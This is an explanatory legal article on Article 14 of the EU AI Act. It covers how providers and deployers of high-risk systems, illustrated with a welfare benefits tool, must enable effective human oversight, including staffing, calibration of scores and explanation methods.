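# Human oversight duties for high-risk systems under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

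## What Article 14 is and when it applies

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. A provider is the person or body that develops a system, or commissions it, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the body that uses the system professionally, such as a hospital or a welfare agency. If a welfare agency buys software to assess benefit claims, the provider must have designed it so that the agency's staff can understand its limits, reject its recommendations and stop it. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others.

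### Which systems are high-risk

The Act sets stricter rules for riskier systems, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since 2 December 2026, apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet a list of requirements, including Article 14. The third level, which includes chatbots and image generators, carries only transparency duties. The Act adds no new requirements for all other systems.

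An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples of safety components. Software that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown is one, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Software that times the closing of lift doors is another, even if the provider only meant to make the lift efficient, because a malfunction could injure someone. A music recommender in a connected toy is not a safety component.

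An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Typical examples are software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates a borrower's credit. Essential services include public benefits. Statewatch's *Annex I* describes this category as covering systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" it.

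A benefits system remains high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists as high-risk a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. A system that only flags claims for a person to check for fraud is also high-risk, because the flag itself can expose the claimant to delay or suspension.

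Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, however, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and performs one of a few limited functions, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must document that decision and register the system. Software that translates benefit applications qualifies, as does software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided the handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. If busy case handlers stop opening the reports and rely on the summaries, the software influences decisions in the way Article 14 is meant to guard against, but Article 14 does not apply to it.

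### A product-safety requirement

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as fundamentally product-safety legislation. The EU has regulated machines, toys and medical devices this way for decades. The law sets essential requirements, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and technical standards supply the detail. EU lawmakers applied the same scheme to AI systems partly to protect people and partly to stop member states from passing different rules that would split the single market.

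This is why Article 14 opens by requiring that systems "shall be designed and developed" so that people can oversee them, rather than by instructing anyone to oversee them. The article is in the same part of the Act as the requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging and accuracy. Other articles set out the deployer's duties. Leiden University (2026) summarises a chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink that reads Article 14 as a duty on providers to build the conditions for effective oversight into their systems. Fink groups those conditions under three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and their working environment.

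The product-safety model fits human oversight less well than it fits most hazards. A guard on a circular saw protects even an inattentive operator, but a stop button or a clear explanation protects people only if somebody uses it at the right moment and for good reasons, which the provider cannot control. Product testing was also not built for many Annex III harms. It cannot measure the injury to someone's rights when they are wrongly refused a benefit. Fink's chapter ends with a related caution against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

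### The five paragraphs and their aim

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the law as at 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. In plain words:

1. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use.
2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
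3. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The provider builds them into the system where that is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
4. The system must enable the overseer, meaning the person to whom the deployer assigns oversight, to do five things "as appropriate and proportionate". These are to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations (the first draft had "fully") and monitor its operation; to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces; to interpret its output correctly; to disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all; and to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.
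5. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

The second paragraph adds that oversight matters "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Better data, testing and documentation should remove the errors that a provider can find in advance, and the overseer deals with the rest. This is a sensible division of labour, but the overseer's part is hard. A case handler has to spot, during an ordinary working day, errors that specialists with time and tools missed or could not fix.

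The Act's drafters wanted safeguards beyond the overseer's alertness. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate, and for mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to step in. Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but do not themselves impose duties. Article 14 does not repeat the call for constraints, so a provider could argue that they are optional.

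### Origins

The idea of human oversight is older than the Act. The European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, and in April 2019 the group published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and describe three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

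The Commission was not planning binding rules at that stage. As Smuha recounts, it changed its mind because of the legal gaps that the expert group pointed out, pressure from civil society and some companies' wish for legal certainty. It published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full draft of the Act in April 2021, which already contained an Article 14 in five paragraphs. According to the chronology on europeansources.info, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023. They signed the Regulation on 13 June 2024.

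Article 14 does not use the terms "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" or "human-in-command" from the 2019 guidelines, although a recital directs readers to those guidelines. Its fourth paragraph includes the substance of "human-in-command" by giving the overseer the power not to use the system "in any particular situation", which closely follows the guidelines' wording. The article does not specify which of the other two approaches to use, and requires only that the measures fit the risk.

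### In the loop, on the loop, and the GDPR

"In the loop" has come to mean almost any human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision takes effect without them, and on the loop if the decision takes effect anyway but they could have prevented or changed it. A system that acts only once a human approves looks much like one that gives a human thirty seconds to veto, but the second system acts even if the human never responds.

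In a benefits office, a case handler who must sign every refusal is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the system pay and refuse claims by itself, and who can halt it, is on the loop. Someone who checks only the overall pattern of decisions is over the loop. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published in the Polish legal publication In Principle, gives the example of software that sets pay rises, where the overseer examines no individual rise and only ensures that the results stay within a defined level of parity.

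Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a process and to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop but is not overseeing the process.

This warning is right, but it is a little too neat as a reading of Article 14, and Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's terms. Article 14(4) singles out systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, and the overseer of such a system will often be the person who decides. Article 14(5) requires two confirmations before anyone acts on a biometric match, and these are a gate by Baum and Laux's definition. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but treat this as a design problem because someone who helps produce a decision is badly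 placed to criticise it. The more cautious reading is that Article 14 leaves open the overseer's position in the decision process but requires that the overseer be able to do the job.

The distinction is more useful for telling Article 14 apart from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains Article 22 as a general prohibition on decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

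The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in the decision, so an organisation can avoid it by adding a real human decision-maker. Adding one makes no difference under Article 14, which covers high-risk systems whether they decide or merely recommend. Article 22 also gives a right to the person whose claim the system refused. Article 14 does not, though that person can complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. Both laws can apply to the same benefits system because the Act leaves data protection law intact.

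Baum and Laux think that well-designed oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the mere human presence that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. The difference is smaller in practice. Levitina points out that the data protection authorities' guidelines already require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that courts have had to rule on cases where the human's role was nominal. She criticizes both laws for doing too little about the quality of the people involved.

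### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The technical standards that providers need to demonstrate compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would check it. The European Union therefore postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14. Article 111 of the Act sets special dates for systems already in use, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new versions together.

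| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring or benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products and safety components | From 2 August 2028, with the exceptions below |
| High-risk systems on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, changed or not |
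| Components of large EU databases, such as the Schengen Information System, in place before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the rule for older systems depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell unchanged copies in 2035 without meeting Article 14. Vendors seldom go long without changing their software, so how much this matters will depend on which changes authorities consider "significant".

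Public authorities get no such permanent exemption, but they do get more time to comply. A benefits system that an agency already runs on 2 December 2027 can stay as it is until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. A system that first comes into service the next day must comply immediately.

The Omnibus may also narrow where Article 14 applies to Annex I products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify cases in which sectoral product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it can limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Machinery is now in Section B of the annex, alongside cars and aircraft, and Article 14 does not apply directly to products in that section. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements have not yet been written, but they should give someone overseeing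 an industrial robot comparable protection.

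## Which duties fall on the provider and which on the deployer

The provider decides how a high-risk system should be overseen, and the deployer supplies the people who oversee it. Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a welfare agency (the deployer) a system that recommends whether to grant, reduce or reclaim housing benefit. One of the agency's case handlers, acting as the overseer, reads each recommendation and makes the decision.

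An organisation can be both provider and deployer. The agency would be both if it had commissioned the system and run it under its own name. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, an agency that used a general office chatbot to assess claims would have both sets of duties.

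### Why the case handler does not take the system out of the high-risk class

Giving the case handler the final say does not exempt the company from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which adding a person does not change. The Act requires human oversight of systems already classified as high-risk, so it would be odd if that oversight also exempted them.

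The person's role matters only as evidence that the system performs one of the limited tasks the Act exempts. The European Commission distinguishes general information from advice on a particular case. A tool that shows the handler the relevant legal provisions could count as preparatory. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about one claimant's application is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. Splitting a system into modules that each look harmless also does not avoid high-risk classification, because the combined configuration counts as one system under the guidelines.

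The guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission acknowledges that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final text by the end of 2026. The final text had not appeared by early December. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, which would be more relevant to how they share oversight.

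### What the provider must do before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Suppose a provider finds in testing that its system often counts back pay as undeclared income, and so recommends reclaiming money that claimants were entitled to. The provider should first try to correct the calculation. If some errors remain, it can have the system flag every claim involving back pay for closer review. It should rely on case handlers to catch only the errors that remain after both steps.

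Article 9 also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system. The company therefore has to make assumptions about a benefits office it may never have visited. If those assumptions are wrong, oversight measures that seemed adequate may fail.

Under Article 14(3), the company can then build oversight measures into the software, leave them to the agency, or do some of each. Built-in measures could include a screen that shows the wage records behind each recommendation, or a block on repayment demands until the handler has entered a reason. The agency's measures could include a weekly check of a random sample of decisions. As the provider, the company must identify both kinds before the system goes on the market or into service, according to the European Commission's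 consolidated text. The agency can add its own measures, but the Act does not rely on them.

The provider gives the agency this information in the instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting its output. The instructions should therefore describe the back-pay problem. But Article 13 does not expressly require a provider to state how long a proper review takes or how many reviewers it assumed when designing the system.

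A provider can also pass on only what it knows. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for hiring software, developed with a bank's developers and compliance staff. It concentrates on software built on another company's language model. The software's provider is responsible for its compliance but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. A benefits system built on such a model would have the same weakness. Its provider could list the errors it had seen in its own tests but might not be able to explain them or predict which new ones a model update would cause.

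### What the agency must do

The deployer's main duties are in Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The article does not define competence, training, authority or support. In a benefits office, competence would mean knowing the benefit rules well enough to recognise a wrong recommendation. Training would cover this system's particular weaknesses, such as its handling of back pay. A handler who needs a manager's signature to reject a recommendation, but not to accept one, may not have enough authority. Support is the vaguest term, but it presumably includes access to the claimant's file and enough time to read it.

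The agency must monitor the running system following the instructions and, where relevant, report back to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory repayment demands could qualify. The agency must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

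Because the agency is a public body, Article 27 also requires it to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how the agency will carry out the oversight measures and what the agency will do if the risks materialise. The agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval. Private firms that provide public services and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must also complete the assessment. A private employer that uses hiring software generally does not have to, although the people who oversee the software have much the same task.

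Some deployers do not realise how many of these duties fall on them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, a practitioner's article for an association of privacy professionals, describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". The practitioner judges an organisation by whether it can produce evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system and how it escalates problems. For the agency, that would mean records of who reviewed which recommendations and what they changed.

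### The general literacy duty and the training that remains

Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, since 2 February 2025, although the Digital Omnibus weakened it.

The original article required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Commission proposed moving this task to itself and the member states, while keeping the training duties of high-risk deployers. Lawmakers kept a duty on organisations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They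 do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

Another law firm's briefing, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model, which means an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. The old wording was already fairly soft, so the change is smaller than it looks. Still, an authority could previously ask whether staff knew enough, and now it can ask little more than whether their employer took reasonable steps to teach them.

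The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* says the literacy duty does not require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The German regulator still advises organisations to record what they do to meet the duty, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

Article 26(2) still imposes a stricter duty towards overseers. The agency must assign people who have the necessary training, and trying to train them is not enough. A general online course on AI might satisfy Article 4, but it would not satisfy Article 26(2) if the case handlers finished it without learning that their system misreads back pay. The provider may also have to offer the agency training as part of its own risk management under Article 9. For benefits systems, both duties start only in December 2027, and until then the Act requires only the weaker literacy measures.

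### How much room the limiting words leave

Three phrases in Article 14 limit what it requires, and the provider decides first how each one applies. A market surveillance authority can later disagree with the provider's decisions.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. This can mean more oversight as well as less, and the three factors may call for different levels. The housing benefit system has little autonomy, since it only makes recommendations, but a wrong repayment demand can push a household into debt. The company would have a weak argument if it cited the low autonomy to justify a bare review screen, because Article 14(4) names systems that make recommendations as a particular concern for automation bias.

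The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to measures that the provider builds into the system. It does not mention cost, so expense alone is a poor excuse for omitting them. Article 14(3) raises a more serious difficulty because it allows "either one or both" kinds of measure. Read literally, this would let the company leave all oversight measures to the agency, even those it could easily have built in. But Article 9 puts design before instructions, and applying that order here is the better reading of a product-safety law. The company should not be able to replace a simple block on unexplained repayment demands with a sentence in the manual.

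The third phrase, "as appropriate and proportionate", limits the five abilities that Article 14(4) requires the system to give its overseers. Some flexibility is sensible because an industrial robot needs a stop button within reach, whereas a system that prepares recommendations overnight may need only a way to cancel the batch. But the phrase does not appear in Article 14(1), which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. The company can therefore use proportionality to argue about which tools the case handlers need, but not to justify a system that nobody can effectively oversee.

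Article 26(3) protects the agency's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's measures, so it can choose which case handlers review recommendations, and when. The provider may leave to the deployer only measures that are "appropriate" for a deployer to carry out. A review routine that no ordinary benefits office could staff would arguably fail that test.

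### When the provider's staffing assumption is wrong

Suppose the system makes 360 recommendations a day to reduce or reclaim benefits. The company tested it with reviewers who spent ten minutes on each one and caught most of the errors. Working at that pace would take ten case handlers, each with six hours a day for casework. The agency assigns four, who have only four minutes for each recommendation and soon stop opening the wage records.

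If the instructions specify ten minutes, the agency is probably in breach of Article 26(1), because it is not following them. It could argue that staffing is part of its freedom under Article 26(3), which takes precedence over the duty to follow instructions. That argument seems weak, because the freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the instructions require only that a trained case handler review each recommendation. The agency has met that requirement and still owes its handlers the necessary support, but it may not know that four minutes is too short for a review, because only the company has seen the test results. The company can answer that people oversaw the system effectively in its tests and that staffing is the agency's responsibility. Both can produce documents that look compliant even though nobody is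 reviewing the claims properly.

The Act's definitions narrow this gap. A system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the company specified ten minutes for a review, a rushed review falls outside the intended purpose but is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 14(2) covers. If the company specified no time, a rushed review is arguably part of normal use, which Article 14(2) also covers. Either way, the company should have planned for rushed reviews. It could, for example, have made the system warn managers when review times fell well below those in its tests. No court has yet ruled on this reading, and a provider would no doubt contest it.

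The agency has two chances to notice the problem itself. The first is the fundamental rights impact assessment, when someone should compare the 60 hours of reviewing with the four people available to do it. But Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight measures, so the agency can write "trained case handlers review every recommendation" without checking whether they have time. The second is monitoring. If the instructions don't mention time and the agency sees its handlers approving claims unread, it has reason to think that using the system as instructed is risky, and it must suspend use. If the instructions do specify ten minutes, the duty to suspend does not clearly apply, because it concerns risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". The agency must then go back to following them, by assigning more handlers or processing fewer claims.

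Providers could prevent much of this by stating in the instructions the review time and caseload at which they tested oversight, and the share of wrong outputs that reviewers caught and corrected. An agency could then see before buying whether it had enough staff.

### What the claimant can ask for

Suppose the agency orders a claimant to repay €2,300 because the system mistook her back pay for undeclared income. Article 26(11) requires the agency to inform her that she is subject to the use of a high-risk AI system. This duty applies to Annex III systems that make decisions about people or assist in making them. Article 26(11) does not specify when the agency must inform her or require any further detail, so a standard sentence on the application form might be enough.

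Under Article 86, she can also ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems when a decision based on their output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A repayment order would normally qualify. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

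A good answer would tell her that the system counted a payment in March as undeclared income and recommended repayment, and that a case handler agreed. She could then point to the payslip that proves the mistake. The agency can give this answer only if it knows what the recommendation was based on, which is why Punzi and colleagues connect this right to the provider's transparency duties. Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to know that the handler spent four minutes on her claim.

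Article 14 does not give a person facing a repayment order the right to have a human decide her case. An agency might still comply with the article if it let the system issue repayment orders by itself while a supervisor monitored it and could intervene, provided the oversight was effective. To insist on a human decision, she would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on national administrative law.

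## Understanding what the system can and cannot do

A case handler who reads a system's recommendation that a claimant owes €2,300 needs some idea of when such recommendations go wrong. Two of the five abilities in Article 14(4) address this. In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (a) covers understanding the system and monitoring it, including detecting and addressing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, and point (c) covers interpreting its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available.

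### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's 2021 draft required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Parliament proposed a "sufficient" understanding in 2023, and the final text uses "properly". In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) see Parliament's change as an admission that complete understanding of a partly autonomous system is hardly feasible. No user of a deep neural network can work out in advance how it will treat every unusual case.

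The adopted text requires overseers to understand only the "relevant" capacities and limitations of the system, a limit that was not in the draft, and the provider is the first to decide which those are. The draft also required overseers to understand the system well enough to detect and address signs of trouble "as soon as possible". The adopted text keeps detection as one of the aims of monitoring but drops the deadline.

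The Act's duty to "properly understand" a system is still demanding. What counts as proper understanding depends on the person's task, and an overseer's task is to prevent or minimise harm. An overseer who cannot say when the system tends to be wrong does not properly understand it, even if they know how to use every control. They do not need to know how the model calculates its outputs. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), an early attempt to turn the draft Act into practical steps, started from a similar requirement that engineers be able to describe accurately what the system can and cannot do. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, says in a non-binding guide that overseers must understand the system "in detail", which sounds closer to the 2021 draft of the Act than to the final text.

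Point (c) does not specify which interpretation tools to use. Griesel and Matschak doubt that lawmakers meant to allow outdated tools, but they note that the wording might cover an outdated tool that still leads to correct interpretations. Tools should therefore be judged by whether handlers read the output correctly, and a provider can only find that out by testing the tool with them.

### Three things an overseer might understand

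A handler may know how often the system makes mistakes, and for which claimants, without knowing why it recommended repayment in a particular case. Even a handler who knows why may not realise that the provider did not design the system for such cases. Handlers need different information for each kind of understanding.

| What the overseer understands | Information that helps | What it leaves open |
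|---|---|---|
| How the system performs, overall and for particular groups | Error rates by subgroup; confidence scores checked against real outcomes | Which individual outputs are wrong |
| Why the system produced this output | Feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar past cases | Whether the output is right |
| Whether this case lies outside the system's scope | A clear statement of scope; warnings of unfamiliar inputs | What the right decision is |

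The provider must give the deployer some of this information, but the duty is often qualified. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must always name the metrics behind their accuracy figures. They must give the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider of benefits software would find it hard to justify leaving out group performance.

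Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 2% of claims involve an overpayment, a system that never flags anything is 98% accurate. Handlers need to know what share of flagged claims involve no overpayment, and how that share differs between groups of claimants.

They are unlikely to notice such a difference themselves. Suppose a handler reviews 36 recommendations a day, six of them about people with irregular working hours, and the system has an error rate of 10% for that group and 5% for everyone else. The handler would encounter about 0.6 errors a day among people with irregular hours and 1.5 among the rest. Even a handler who caught every error would probably conclude that the system did worse on people with regular hours.

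*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates correcting single outputs from oversight based on data gathered over days or weeks, and gives group fairness as an example of the latter. The agency cannot leave all the monitoring under point (a) to its case handlers. Somebody has to look at the totals, and the provider has to build a system that can produce them.

### What a score of 0.87 means

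Suppose the screen shows a score of 0.87 beside the recommendation to reclaim €2,300. The handler cannot tell from the screen what the number means. Most handlers would read it as an 87% chance that the agency overpaid the claimant. But it might be a rank, meaning that the claim looks riskier than 87% of all claims, or a raw model output that rises with risk but does not match the actual frequency of overpayment.

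If the provider means the score as a probability, it has to be calibrated. A system is calibrated if, among all the cases that get a score *s*, the share that turn out true is also *s*:

P(overpayment | score = *s*) = *s*

To check this, the provider collects past claims with scores close to 0.87 and finds out how many involved an overpayment. If 870 out of 1,000 did, handlers can read 0.87 as an 87% chance of overpayment. If only 600 did, the score is too high, and they should read it as 60%. The check needs many cases because a small sample leaves the real rate uncertain. If 87 out of 100 claims involved an overpayment, the real rate could plausibly lie between 79% and 92%. With 870 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 85% to 89%.

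A system can pass this test overall and still fail for one group. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims are ordinary and 100 involve back pay, which the system often misreads. The agency had actually overpaid 819 of the ordinary claimants (91%) but only 51 of those with back pay (51%). The total is still 870, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. The handler sees the same 0.87 for a claimant with back pay, even though the recommendation is right only about half the time for that group.

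The outcomes must also come from a reliable source. If an agency counts a recommendation as correct whenever a handler approved it, and handlers approve claims without reading them, nearly every recommendation will look correct. The agency can avoid this by having someone re-examine a random sample of claims without seeing the system's score. It also needs to repeat the check whenever the benefit rules or the model change, because the scores may no longer match the outcomes.

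Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If one claim in ten involves an overpayment, a system that gives every claim a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the agency decide which claims to examine.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions calibration. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* recommends confidence scores so that operators can judge how reliable an output is. This is good advice only if the provider has checked their calibration and tells deployers the results, preferably by group. A provider that displays scores without doing so has a weak case that it enabled operators to "correctly interpret" the output.

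### Cases outside the system's scope

Calibration results hold only for cases like the ones in the test. Suppose a claimant receives a foreign pension twice a year in another currency, and the training data contained nothing similar. The model will usually produce a score anyway, and it may well be high.

According to the EDPS briefing, people often wrongly assume that systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on, unless its designers gave it an explicit way to stop and alert someone. One of the briefing's examples is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. The system's training data had contained too few such scenes.

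The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should refer claims with complex or unclear circumstances to a person, such as those where income records conflict with the declared income. Simple rules can do this for problems the provider already knows about. For other problems, the provider can have the system measure how much a claim differs from its training data and show a warning when the difference exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, handlers will get so many warnings that they stop reading them.

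A warning of this kind would probably catch the foreign pension but miss the back pay. Back pay is common, so the training data may contain many examples of it, yet the system still misjudges it. Handlers would learn of the problem only from the error rate for claims involving back pay.

### How explanation methods work

Providers use explanation methods to show why a system produced a particular output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, covers three forms of explanation: highlights of the important parts of the input, free-text reasons, and step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Highlighting methods give each part of the input an importance score. One approach deletes or masks a part and records how much the output changes. Another, LIME, fits a simple model that approximates the complex one around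 a single case. A third uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each part over all the combinations in which it could appear. For a system that works on data fields instead of text, the same methods score each field to produce a feature attribution.

An example shows how Shapley values work. Suppose two facts affect the claimant's score: an unexplained deposit in March and a missing payslip. The score would be 0.20 with neither fact, 0.70 with only the deposit, and 0.30 with only the missing payslip. With both, it is 0.87. The deposit adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.57 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.535. The missing payslip adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.17 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.135. The two values add up to 0.67, the rise from 0.20 to 0.87.

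The handler now knows that the deposit influenced the system's output most, so it is a good place to start looking. The attribution describes the system correctly, but it would be the same whether the deposit was undeclared wages or back pay. The handler needs the payslip to find out which it was.

Counterfactuals describe what would have changed the result, for example that the system would not have recommended repayment if there had been no March deposit. AESIA recommends them for point (c), along with using plain language and moving from the general to the particular. In its example of a system that grants public aid, a family whose application is rejected can learn what conditions would have led to approval. Similar past cases with known outcomes can also help, provided some of them involve the same complication as the current case.

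Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, a plausible one makes sense to the reader, and a useful one helps the reader do the task. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Griesel and Matschak call it "ersatz understanding" when a simple model imitates a complex one inaccurately and users come to believe they understand the system. For Article 14, usefulness matters most, because the overseer's task is to catch errors.

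### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Two rates measure how well an overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches and corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes. A good explanation raises detection without causing more false overrides, or reduces false overrides without reducing detection. If both rates fall, people may just be agreeing with the system more often.

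*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. An AI model gave them advice that was right in 75% of cases, measured against the judgement of three car experts. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or both.

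| What participants saw | Detection rate | False override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% across the groups. The detection rate went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, mainly because the advice was usually right and people followed it more. If the advice had usually been wrong, as it might be for one badly served group of claimants, following it more would have made decisions worse.

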